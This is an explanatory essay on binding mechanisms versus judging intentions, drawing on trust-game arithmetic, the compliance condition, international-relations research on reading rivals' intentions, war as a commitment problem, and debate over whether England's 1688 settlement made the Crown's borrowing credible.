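# Binding an actor instead of judging its intentions: constitutions, inspections, hostages, hardware limits and divided control

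## What is a binding mechanism, and how does it differ from judging intentions?

A binding mechanism is an arrangement that makes breaking an agreement impossible or unprofitable, whatever the aims of the party it binds. Examples include constitutions that limit a ruler's powers, bonds that a contractor forfeits for bad work, inspections of weapons sites, and safes that no single employee can open. People use such arrangements when they must depend on someone whose aims they cannot observe, such as a government, a business partner, a rival state, or a company that develops artificial intelligence. The alternative is to judge the other party's intentions and rely only on those who seem well-meaning. Most real arrangements combine the two. The theory comes from political thought, economics and game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide), and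 much of it concerns how far binding can replace judging intentions.

The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed a maxim of political writers that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave who pursues only his private interest. On this view, subjects protected only by their rulers' good will have "no security at all". In a 1742 essay, excerpted in the economics blog Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5100* (2025), Hume wrote that absolute governments depend heavily on whoever runs them, but that the checks of a free government should make it "the interest, even of bad men, to act for the public good".

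### The trust game

A small model, the trust game, shows what is at stake. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, credits it to the economists Partha Dasgupta and David Kreps. There are two players. A moves first and decides whether to rely on B. If A does, B decides whether to honour that reliance or betray it. With the numbers used here, the payoffs are:

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
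|---|---|---|
| A does not rely on B | 0 | 0 |
| A relies on B, and B honours it | 3 | 3 |
| A relies on B, and B betrays it | −5 | 5 |

Both players prefer the second line to the first. But once A has relied on B, B gets 5 by betraying A and only 3 by being honest, so B will betray A if it cares only about these payoffs. A can foresee this and stays away, which leaves both with 0. Economists call this a commitment problem. Even when the parties know each other's present aims, they fail to agree because one of them will later have reason to break its promise.

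But A may suspect that B is not so single-minded. An actor's type is the set of lasting aims that determine how it would behave if nothing constrained it. Let p be the probability that B is of a trustworthy type, one that honours reliance without outside pressure. Relying on B then brings A an average of 3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5, while staying away brings 0. A should therefore rely on B only if p exceeds 5/8, or 62.5%. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, derive a threshold of this kind for dealings that may repeat. For a single meeting, the threshold is A's possible loss divided by the sum of its possible loss and possible gain, here 5/(5 + 3).

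That is judging intentions, and it depends entirely on p. A can also reduce the loss from a wrong guess without learning anything about B. *Improving Outcomes in the Trust Game* (Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues, 2017), a study of trust in Oman, the United States and Vietnam, considers insurance for the player in A's position. If insurance cut A's loss from 5 to 1, the threshold would drop from 5/8 to 1/4, although B would be just as tempted as before.

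The other route is to remove B's incentive to betray. Betrayal earns B 2 more than honesty does. If betrayal is penalized with probability 0.5, B expects to lose half the penalty, so the penalty must be at least 4 to cancel the gain. A penalty of exactly 4 leaves B indifferent, and we assume that an indifferent B keeps its word. With this penalty in place, A can rely on a purely self-interested B, even if p is zero. A sure reward of 2 for honesty would have the same effect.

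*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, a paper on the psychology of cooperation, uses separate terms for judging a partner's intentions and relying on a binding mechanism. It defines trust as an evaluation of the partner from incomplete information, and assurance as the perception that the partner's incentives will lead it to cooperate. In everyday speech, "trust" covers both. Someone who says "I trust my bank" may mean either that the bankers are honest or that the regulator is watching.

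### The compliance condition

In general form, a penalty deters a self-interested actor when

q × L ≥ G

where G is the gain from breaking the agreement, L is the loss that the penalty inflicts, and q is the chance that the penalty actually follows. This is the compliance condition. Raub's result for a player who pledges something of value in advance is the special case in which the loss is certain: the pledge binds if it is worth more to its owner than the gain from betrayal, which here means more than 2.

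The chance q depends on both a verifier, who must establish that B broke the agreement, and an enforcer, who must impose the penalty. It is 0.5 if the verifier notices every betrayal and the enforcer acts half the time, or if the verifier notices half of them and the enforcer always acts. As q shrinks, the penalty L has to grow in proportion. At a q of 0.01, L would have to be 200 in this game, and B may not have 200 to lose. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes a contractor who has no assets to pay damages and cannot legally be imprisoned for debt. Such a contractor may be unable to strike a bargain at all, however much both sides want one.

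So far B has cared only about the payoffs in the table. Przepiorka and Diekmann list other reasons why someone might not betray, among them guilt and internalised norms of fairness. Let d stand for how much B itself dislikes betrayal, on the same scale as the payoffs. The condition becomes

q × L + d ≥ G

If d is large enough, the condition holds without any penalty, which is what it means for B to be trustworthy. But d can also be negative, if B enjoys harming A. The table below shows how large a penalty each type of B would need when q = 0.5 and G = 2, for an A who thinks three types are possible.

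| Type of B | Chance, in A's estimate | d | Smallest penalty that restrains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 50% | 3 | none |
| Self-interested | 40% | 0 | 4 |
| Hostile | 10% | −3 | 10 |

Without a penalty, only the conscientious type honours reliance. The chance that B is this type is 50%, below the 5/8 that A needs, so A does not rely on B. With a penalty of 4, the self-interested type also complies. A can now expect honesty nine times in ten and an average payoff of 2.2, and should rely on B, although a hostile B would still betray. Binding has replaced only part of the judgement here, because A still needs to believe that hostile types are rare. With a penalty of 10, all three types comply, so A gets 3 for certain, whatever the percentages in the second column.

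This last case is full substitution, in which the compliance condition holds for every type that A thinks possible. This standard follows Hume's maxim and is demanding because the penalty must be large enough to make even the worst of those types comply. If it never occurs to A that B might be hostile, A will set the penalty at 4 and think that is enough. Binding removes the need to know which type B is, but A must still have some idea of how bad the worst type could be and how much it could gain.

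*Efficiency in the trust game*, by Bracht and Feltovich, reports a laboratory version of this game in which the player in B's position placed money in escrow and lost it by betraying A. When players chose an amount high enough to outweigh the temptation, the outcomes were efficient, as the condition predicts. The results were much the same when the experimenters imposed the escrow. When the high escrow was unavailable or the other player had not chosen it, players in A's position invested much less, but still a substantial amount, and their investment declined over time. People evidently assume at first that strangers have some positive d, and then lower their estimate.

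### Impossible, unprofitable, or merely promised

The condition covers agreements that B could break but would lose something by breaking. Sometimes the option to break an agreement can be removed altogether. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, distinguishes between making a commitment credible by eliminating some of an actor's options and doing so by attaching penalties to them. Hernán Cortés eliminated an option when he sank his boats so that his men could not withdraw. A man who wants to lose weight attaches a penalty to overeating when he authorises his boss to cut his wages by 5% for every extra kilo, though he can still overeat.

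In the trust game, elimination means deleting the third line of the payoff table. A then doesn't need to estimate q, L or d, and is safe even from a B who would accept ruin for the pleasure of betrayal. Elimination is therefore the stronger of the two mechanisms where it is available. But it is rarer than it looks, because a law that forbids something does not remove the option the way a sunken boat does. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that commitments made through rules are never fully credible because rules are not physical devices, and enough people can always decide to override them. Most legal prohibitions therefore belong with the mechanisms that penalize betrayal.

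A bare promise does neither. If a self-interested B promises beforehand to be honest, it still gets 5 from betrayal and 3 from honesty. A promise might work through d, since some people dislike breaking their word, but then A has to judge B's character again. *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts* reports, from earlier experiments and its own, that partners give more weight to past behaviour than to non-binding verbal pledges.

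The same test applies to threats of punishment. A penalty that nobody will have reason to impose adds nothing to q. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes a customer who threatens to complain about poor service when complaining would be more trouble than it was worth. The company sees that the customer will not bother and provides bad service anyway.

An actor's good conduct may reflect voluntary or enforced restraint, which can look identical from outside. Voluntary restraint is holding back when the actor could have acted otherwise without penalty. Enforced restraint is holding back because a binding mechanism prevents or punishes the alternative.

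### Gaining by giving up options

A self-interested B also benefits from facing a penalty for betrayal. If nobody can punish B, A stays away and B gets 0. A sufficient penalty makes betrayal unprofitable, so A is willing to work with B, and B gets 3.

Schelling centred his theory of bargaining on the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "$16,000 and no more" is unconvincing. If he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than he is willing to pay. His statement is then true, and the seller can only take the offer or leave it.

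The house buyer binds himself to get a larger share at the seller's expense, but in the trust game both sides gain. Schelling's example of this mutual gain is the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list with the right to sue among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that no one could take to court would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because the right to be sued is in effect the power to make a promise.

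Collins notes that a commitment works only if others can observe it and the actor can't reverse it. His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it. Making a commitment irreversible is harder. In Schelling's house example, the seller could find the third party to the buyer's bet and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released, so the bet binds the buyer only as long as the third party refuses such offers.

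Observation limits binding in another way, because a mechanism binds only the conduct that a verifier can check, which may differ from the conduct that anyone cares about. Schelling points out that a threat has to attach to overt acts, since nobody can see intentions, and often to acts that matter only because they are visible, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. Agreements have the same difficulty. An employer who wants effort from a salesman may have to pay a commission on sales, because the employer can't observe effort.

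### What conduct reveals about type

Conduct helps an observer judge an actor's intentions only when different types of actor would behave differently. A signal is conduct that shifts an observer's belief about an actor's type for this reason. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's example, a used-car dealer sends a signal by offering a three-year guarantee, because a dealer in bad cars could not afford to offer one. In screening, the uninformed party offers a choice that different types will answer differently. For example, an employer might offer costly training on condition that anyone who leaves early repays part of the cost, and see who declines.

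Pooling occurs when all types behave alike, so an actor's behaviour doesn't reveal its type. If the law required every dealer to give the guarantee, buyers would be better protected but would learn nothing about the dealer from it. The penalty of 10 in the trust game has the same effect. Conscientious, self-interested and hostile types all honour A's reliance, so A cannot tell afterwards which type it dealt with.

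Good signals are not always available. Suppose B could burn money in front of A before A decides. A conscientious B gains 3 when A relies on it, while a self-interested B gains 5 by betrayal, so the self-interested B would burn any sum that the conscientious one would. Przepiorka and Diekmann solve this problem by having A and B deal repeatedly. With these numbers, a B who sees more than a 40% chance of another round each time values the relationship at more than 5, and so would burn a sum that a B with no future in view would not. In their experiments on such a game in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, the chance to signal did not raise the overall level of trust, and under some conditions it lowered it. They attribute this to the many players who honoured trust despite having short-term incentives.

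### Five families of mechanism

Binding mechanisms differ in which part of the problem they act on.

- Constitutions lay down what a ruler may do and make those rules hard to change and costly to break.
- Divided control spreads a decision over several people so that none can act alone; Schelling mentions watchmen assigned in random pairs, which makes them harder to bribe or threaten.
- Hostages are things of value to the party making a promise, placed where that party will lose them if it breaks its word.
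- Inspection gives a verifier access to sites, records or equipment, and so raises the chance that a breach comes to light.
- Hardware limits build the restraint into a device, from the time lock on a bank vault to computer chips that report on or restrict the AI work they perform.

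## Can intentions be read, and would knowing them be enough?

People bind an actor instead of relying on its intentions for two reasons. First, outsiders may be unable to tell what the actor wants. Second, even if its aims are plain today, it may later have different aims or a much better chance of pursuing the same ones. Much of the research on both problems comes from the study of relations between states, which have no court above them and may lose their independence if they misjudge a rival.

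### Asking, and watching

In the trust game, A's decision depended on p, its estimate of the chance that B is trustworthy. The simplest way to improve that estimate would be to ask B. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, explains why asking rarely works between rivals. In his model, state A wants to take disputed territory and does not know how much state B will give up before fighting. B can announce what it would fight for. But if A took less after some announcements than after others, every B, resolute or not, would make the announcement that led A to take least, so A would learn nothing from it.

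On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it meant to fight. Fearon recounts that three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

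In this model, B wants to look more dangerous than it is. A state that wants others to lower their guard has reason to look less dangerous than it is, and its assurances are just as hard to believe.

Outsiders can also try to judge a state's intentions by its characteristics and actions. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither is a reliable guide, so great powers cannot be confident that a rival is peaceful. He summarized his reasons in a 2015 *International Security* policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

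Rosato begins with domestic character. It is hard to tell whether a state seeks security or domination, and historians with archives and hindsight still disagree about which of the two Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted. Even a correct answer might not help much, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. A shared ideology does not guarantee peace either. Rosato's main example is the First World War, in which Germany fought four other liberal great powers, though this counts against the theory only if Imperial Germany was liberal. He also argues that democratic leaders can use their authority and their access to secret information to get the policies they want. He adds that democracies are no more peaceful than other states, but even if that is true on average, it would not settle how one democracy treats another.

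He thinks conduct is no better a guide to intentions. Great powers seldom disarm significantly, because doing so may leave them vulnerable. Buying only defensive weapons would be informative if those weapons could be identified, but the governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not identify them. Past restraint is a guide to the future only if the leader, goals and circumstances all stay the same.

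Rosato also dismisses membership of international institutions, arguing that bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force nor allowed penalties for rule-breakers. This goes too far, since the UN Charter prohibits the use of force and provides for sanctions. His more persuasive point is that nobody can make the most powerful members obey.

### How much confidence does anyone need?

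Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Glaser and Kydd had both developed theories in which peaceful states can identify themselves through costly gestures. In Kydd's account, trust can grow in stages. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, quotes Kydd's example of two states that sign a trade treaty and, reassured by each other's cooperation, then sign a more important one on security.

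Rosato answered more fully in his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. In the chapter *Against Optimism* he considers, among others, the argument that several weak clues might together amount to a strong one. He also examines periods that other historians regard as times of mutual trust, including the rapprochement between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the end of the Cold War. He concludes that even then each side was acutely uncertain about the other's intentions and competed with it for security.

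If he is right about these cases, great powers rarely or never become confident of each other's intentions. But an actor often doesn't need to be confident. In the trust game, A should rely on B once p exceeds 5/8. Suppose A starts with p at 50%, and B then makes a friendly gesture that 80% of trustworthy types would make but only 40% of untrustworthy ones. A's estimate rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds. A should now rely on B, even though the gesture is weak evidence and A will be wrong a third of the time.

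A needs much stronger evidence when betrayal would be a catastrophe. If it stood to lose 50 instead of 5, it would need to be 94% sure that B was trustworthy. If it started out 50% sure, it would need to see a gesture that a trustworthy B was about 17 times as likely to make as an untrustworthy one. Rosato's pessimism is therefore most convincing about the cases he chose, in which a mistake could mean conquest. It is a poor guide to everyday dealings between firms or people, where the stakes are lower and weak evidence is enough.

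### Why a peaceful state may not show that it is peaceful

To be that convincing, a gesture has to be one that hostile states would hardly ever make. Yoder argues that such gestures are often too dangerous for well-meaning states as well. A state that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to that neighbour and to everyone else. If it buys defensive weapons when offensive ones are more efficient, it gets less security for its money, a problem that Yoder says Kydd and Glaser acknowledge.

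In the trust game, a trustworthy B gains 3 when A relies on it. If the only convincing gesture would expose B to third parties at an expected loss of 4, B will not make it. Neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy types then make the gesture, so A cannot tell them apart.

Signals that tie an actor's hands avoid this drawback. Yoder follows Fearon in distinguishing tied hands, which harm an actor only if it goes back on its word, from sunk costs, which it bears whatever it does later. An actor that means what it says therefore loses nothing by tying its hands. Leaders tie their hands when they issue a public threat, because voters may punish them for backing down.

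Public assurances bind leaders much less than public threats do. Voters tend to punish leaders more readily for concessions than for toughness, so a leader who breaks a promise of restraint may lose little. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for abandoning a threat, or didn't punish the broken assurance at all. Allies might punish the breach instead, but only if they disapprove of it and could manage without the state that committed it.

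Intentions are harder to read when the actor is growing stronger. A weak state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it grows, so that stronger states don't oppose it. By the early 2000s, China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. American observers could conclude little from this, because a hostile China would also have had reason to behave well until it was stronger.

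Unfriendly conduct can be equally hard to interpret. China's claims in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States has much more to fear from some of these motives than from others. A state with wide ambitions will claim narrow ones, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. But sometimes the narrow explanation is true. The United States quarrelled repeatedly with Britain over the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century, and once these disputes were settled in its favour, the two countries proved to have largely compatible aims.

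Yoder allows that reassurance may still be possible. A declining power could oppose a rising one to a limited extent however the rising power behaves, which reduces the reward for pretending to be friendly. It could also withdraw from a region and see how the rising power behaves with fewer constraints. Both are forms of screening, but the second is risky because it works by removing restraint.

### What governments look at

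Governments may not be careful observers of each other's intentions. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo examined how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how American officials under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term judged the Soviet Union. She drew on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

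She compared three explanations. In the first, observers look at actions that require a sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. In the second, they look at military capabilities. In the third, which she calls selective attention, leaders and intelligence agencies pick out different evidence for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Leaders give great weight to vivid impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts in person, and interpret everything else through what they already believe. A hawkish leader may dismiss even a concession that required a sacrifice as a trick, or as forced on the adversary by a weak economy. Intelligence agencies focus on counting weapons because they are good at it.

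The three cases fitted selective attention better than either alternative. Yarhi-Milo's study suggests that a state could make the sacrifice that theory recommends and still fail to convince the people it was meant for. The study doesn't show that intentions are unreadable, because she did not ask whether the officials' judgements were correct.

In a conference paper, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) reached a similar result using statistics. He studied countries with plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium, which can serve either power stations or bombs. Governments have misjudged nuclear programmes in both directions. In 1972 an American diplomatic telegram reported that India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons, and India set off a nuclear explosion two years later. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was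 continuing its weapons programmes, which led to war.

Fuhrmann tested three costly signals that might reveal a country's nuclear intentions: public statements that it will build a bomb, commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and heavy investment in nuclear power. None had a statistically detectable relationship with whether other states targeted the country in military disputes. But countries with this nuclear technology were significantly more likely to be targeted if a former rebel led them.

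Military disputes are only an indirect measure of belief, since a government may suspect a country of seeking a bomb and still decide not to confront it. Signals have also evidently worked in some cases. Fuhrmann notes that many observers in Moscow and Washington considered the question of West German nuclear weapons settled once Bonn ratified the treaty in 1975. But a leader's youth as a rebel is weak evidence about a nuclear programme, and it is worrying if governments respond to it more than to treaties.

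Reading some actors' intentions more accurately would matter less than it seems. Yarhi-Milo's classification of states includes opportunists, which would like more power but will not pursue it when the likely losses look heavy. Like the self-interested B of the trust game, an opportunist is safe to live with as long as those losses stay heavy.

### When everyone's aims are known

Even without these difficulties, states might still fight, although knowing exactly what every other state wanted and how strong it was would seem to remove the reason to. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) starts from a model in which states have this knowledge. Two states dispute territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.7, but the war destroys a fifth of the value. A can therefore expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and will accept an offer of that much. That leaves B with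 0.44, whereas it could expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from fighting. B gains 0.2 by settling, which is the amount the war would have destroyed, and it gains this much however likely A is to win.

The result depends on the parties bargaining only once. It can fail if they must bargain again after one of them has become stronger. This is the international form of the commitment problem. Fearon treats it as a cause of war separate from ignorance, because it can arise even when both states agree entirely about their situation.

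An example with two periods shows how. In each period, the two sides have a prize of 1 to divide. A would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. A war in the first period settles who gets both prizes. War reduces A's payoff by 0.1 for each period that it decides. Both sides know all of this.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in each period, or 1.2 in total. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole prize, 1, in the first period. In the second period A could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, so B has no reason to concede more than 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, less than the 1.2 it expects from fighting, so A attacks.

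| A's choice | First period | Second period | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Keep the peace without a guarantee | at most 1 | 0.1 | at most 1.1 |
| Keep the peace with a guarantee of 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The third line shows what a binding guarantee would achieve. If B hands over the first prize and is bound to concede 0.25 of the second, A gets 1.25 and prefers peace. If war costs B as much as it costs A, B can expect 0.2 in each period from fighting, or 0.4 altogether. Under the guarantee B gets nothing in the first period and 0.75 in the second, so it would also prefer to be bound.

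B's promise alone is not enough, because in the second period B can offer 0.1 instead of 0.25, and A will be too weak by then to do better by fighting. Breaking the promise gains B 0.15. By the compliance condition, the guarantee holds only if the chance of punishment times the penalty (q × L) is at least 0.15. If the chance is one half, the penalty must be at least 0.3.

A has complete information here, and B need not be malicious. A already knows that B is self-interested, so A would still attack even after reading B's present aims perfectly. Better knowledge of those aims therefore cannot replace binding in this case.

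Whether peace requires a guarantee depends on how far and how fast power shifts. B can give A the whole first prize, which is 0.4 more than A could expect from fighting in that period. But in the second period A receives 0.5 less than an early war would have brought it, so the compensation falls short. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, B would later concede 0.3, peace would be worth up to 1.3 to A, and no guarantee would be necessary.

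Powell finds that such large, rapid shifts lie behind several seemingly different situations. One is preventive war, as in the example. Another is pre-emptive attack, where striking first gives an advantage. A third is a dispute over something that confers power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, because a state that gives it up will be weaker the next time the two sides bargain.

Some historical evidence supports separating these causes of war from ignorance. Powell points out that many civil wars last far too long for mutual ignorance to be a plausible explanation. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon later observed that after a few years of fighting in these wars, the two sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve well.

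Britain's dealings with Hitler show that learning an adversary's aims can also make war more likely. In 1938 a senior Foreign Office official thought Germany might keep expanding after taking Austria and the Sudetenland, but did not want to rush to that conclusion. Doubt about Germany's aims encouraged further concessions. By August 1939 it had largely gone. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him", and Britain went to war within days.

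### Aims that change

In the two-period example, B's aims stay fixed and only its opportunities change. Aims can change too, and Rosato considers this a greater obstacle than the difficulty of reading current aims. New leaders come to power with new ideas, and existing leaders may reconsider their aims when alliances, technology or the balance of power shift.

Suppose that B's present government is sure to keep a promise of 0.25, and that A knows this. Another government may still be in office by the second period. A gets 0.25 if the new government feels bound by the promise and 0.1 if it doesn't. Peace is at least as good for A as war only if the chance that the promise survives is at least two-thirds. If the chance is lower, A attacks even though it knows that the present government is honest. A guarantee can prevent this only if it still holds after the government that gave it has left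 office.

Powell identifies the same mechanism within countries, in models of coups, transitions to democracy and long civil wars where rival factions cannot commit to a division of wealth or power. A faction with a temporary advantage has reason to use it while it lasts, even if it understands its opponents perfectly.

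## How can a constitution restrain a ruler whose aims are unknown?

People write constitutions partly to obtain guarantees that outlast the governments that give them. Scholars have argued most about the case of England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced King James II with his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argued that the settlement made it hard for any monarch, honest or not, to cheat the government's lenders. Lenders' conduct is a useful test of this claim because they lose their own money if they misjudge a king.

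### Why lenders did not trust the Crown

Lending to a king is a version of the trust game. Once he has the money he can keep it, and his main reason to repay is that he may want to borrow again. If he owes £100,000 and being able to borrow in future is worth £180,000 to him, he repays. But if a war then leaves him an even chance of losing his throne, future borrowing is worth only £90,000 to him on average, so he defaults.

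A ruler has the same character in peace and in war, but North and Weingast point out that early modern rulers cared least about their reputations when war threatened their survival, which was also when they most needed money.

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, were short of money even in peacetime. In 1617 the Crown's revenue was £450,000 and its spending £486,000. That year James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, and the lenders received nothing more until 1628. Historians call such loans "forced loans" because the Crown obtained them by threats. When it demanded another in 1626, it imprisoned leading refusers or pressed them into service abroad.

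James's other promises were no more reliable. He offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

The courts offered little protection because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him, as he did Chief Justice Coke in 1616–17. The king could also take cases to the Star Chamber, a royal court that sometimes reversed judgments against the Crown. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but in 1672 Charles II still stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

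### What changed after 1688

North and Weingast describe several changes that affected different parts of the compliance condition. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Parliament could also audit his spending, which made a breach easier to detect. Judges kept their posts during good behaviour, so he could no longer dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. Two kings had lost their thrones within forty years, which made the penalty for a serious breach plain. Parliament also agreed to vote enough taxes to run the government, which reduced the king's need to break his promises.

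New financial arrangements supported these rules. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 a group of lenders formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest to the Bank, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments. A default would therefore have made it hard for the government to borrow more.

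Parliament might have abused its power just as the kings had. North and Weingast argue that the settlement guarded against this by creating several veto points, which are people or bodies that must consent to a decision. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorize it, and independent courts could obstruct both.

Their main evidence is the growth of government borrowing:

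| Year | Government debt | Interest rate on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, on small short-term loans |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

The government paid 14% interest on its first large long-term loan, in 1693. From 1688 to 1697, its debt rose from 2–3% of national income to about 40%.

### Did lenders trust the government more?

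The risk premium, the extra interest that lenders demand because a borrower may not pay, is a better measure of trust than the interest rate, which can fall simply because rates are falling elsewhere too. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a working paper with the same main title as North and Weingast's article, found that Britain's premium stayed high after the Revolution and rose in the following decades. British rates moved with Dutch ones and reacted to wars and political instability. Britain's debt per head remained lower than Holland's for more than a century.

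The economic historian Gregory Clark tested the broader claim that the Revolution made private property safer. According to Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Clark examined the returns on land, houses and other assets that charities held between 1540 and 1837. If investors had feared royal confiscation before 1688, they should have demanded higher returns then than afterwards, but Clark found no fall in returns.

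Cox objects that a greedy king would probably have targeted charities last. But in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, Pincus and Robinson largely agree with Clark that the Revolution did not make property more secure, even though they regard it as a turning point. The broader claim therefore looks weak. Clark's evidence is less relevant to government loans, since a king could default on those without taking anyone's land.

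For such loans, the interest rate may be the wrong thing to measure. In the example above, the king at war repays only if he owes £90,000 or less. At 10% interest, lenders can safely lend him about £82,000. If they charge 50% to cover their risk, the safe amount drops to £60,000, because a higher rate makes default more tempting. Cautious lenders will therefore limit the size of their loans rather than just charge more. Cox concludes that greater trust should have appeared mainly as larger loans, as do Pincus and Robinson.

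Cox reports that England had no long-term government debt before 1693, £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. A greater wish to borrow cannot fully explain this increase, since the Stuarts had also wanted money and failed to get it.

But the government had also become richer. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. They had doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. A government with three times the income can carry more debt even if it is no more honest. We can't tell from the borrowing figures alone how much of the change came from greater income and how much from more believable promises. The two are also connected, because on Cox's account Parliament granted the extra taxes only once it could control how the king spent them.

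### Which rules were new?

Pincus and Robinson find few new rules in the settlement of 1689 that could have made the Crown more reliable. The Declaration of Rights stated that parliaments should meet frequently, but a fourteenth-century statute had already required one every year. In 1644, during the Civil War, Parliament had also set up a committee to examine public accounts, and Charles II had to accept a similar commission in 1667. The threat of removal was not new either, since Charles I had been beheaded in 1649. In work that Cox discusses, Peter Murrell likewise argues that the Bill of Rights mostly repeated old rights over taxation, and that the important changes had come gradually over the preceding decades.

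Practice nevertheless changed sharply. Parliament has met every year since 1689, and its sessions soon averaged 112 days, almost twice as long as before. Pincus and Robinson conclude that power had shifted towards Parliament, which could now enforce rules that kings had previously evaded.

Cox agrees that many of the rules were old but thinks the critics overlooked the ones that mattered. His first example is the time limit on taxes. James II had received most of his revenue for life. Parliament granted William the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five years. When each grant expired, he had to return to Parliament or lose the money.

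Cox measures Parliament's hold over a king by the value of the revenue it could end, as a share of his total revenue:

T ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T)

Here T is the yearly revenue that will lapse in n years unless Parliament renews it, P is the permanent revenue, and r is the king's discount rate. William received about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox treats £0.7 million as permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.2 million within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that threat was worth £2.0 million, or 69% of his revenue. For James II the figure was 7%.

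Parliament also gained control over new borrowing. The loans it authorized each year equalled about 5% of royal income under Charles II and James II, but 75% in the first years of William and Mary. War with France explains part of this increase, but the figure was still 46% in 1699 and 1700, after the war had ended.

Cox's third reform, ministerial responsibility, gave Parliament a punishment it could credibly threaten. Threats to depose the king or cut off his funds in wartime were hard to believe, because the first risked civil war and the second risked defeat. Under the new practice, which developed over several years, the king could act only on a minister's advice, and Parliament could force the minister out by threatening to withhold funds. Removing a minister did far less damage to the country, so the threat was more believable. In terms of the compliance condition, the penalty for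 a breach became smaller but much more likely.

Cox also disputes how veto points protected lenders. When the taxes set aside for a loan brought in too little, the government needed a further tax to pay its lenders, and either the Crown or Parliament could cause a default by vetoing it. He therefore thinks Parliament's power to stop the king from borrowing was what protected lenders, because Parliament was more likely to fund a debt it had approved.

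### Why a written limit does not enforce itself

The history of the old rules shows that people can write a limit down long before anyone enforces it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats enforcement as a coordination problem among citizens. They can restrain a ruler only if enough of them act together, so they must agree on what counts as a breach and expect one another to resist it. A limit enforces itself when the ruler complies out of self-interest because he expects that resistance.

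A small example shows the difficulty. Two groups of citizens each have property worth 8, and the king takes 3 from each. Resistance costs a group 1 and succeeds only if both groups resist, in which case they recover their losses. Each group then faces these outcomes:

| | The other group resists | The other group submits |
|---|---|---|
| This group resists | 7 | 4 |
| This group submits | 5 | 5 |

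Neither group regrets its choice if both resist the king or both submit. A group should resist only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will too. A written rule can raise each group's estimate of that chance by giving both the same description of a breach. If they have different ideas of what the king may do, each may doubt that the other will act.

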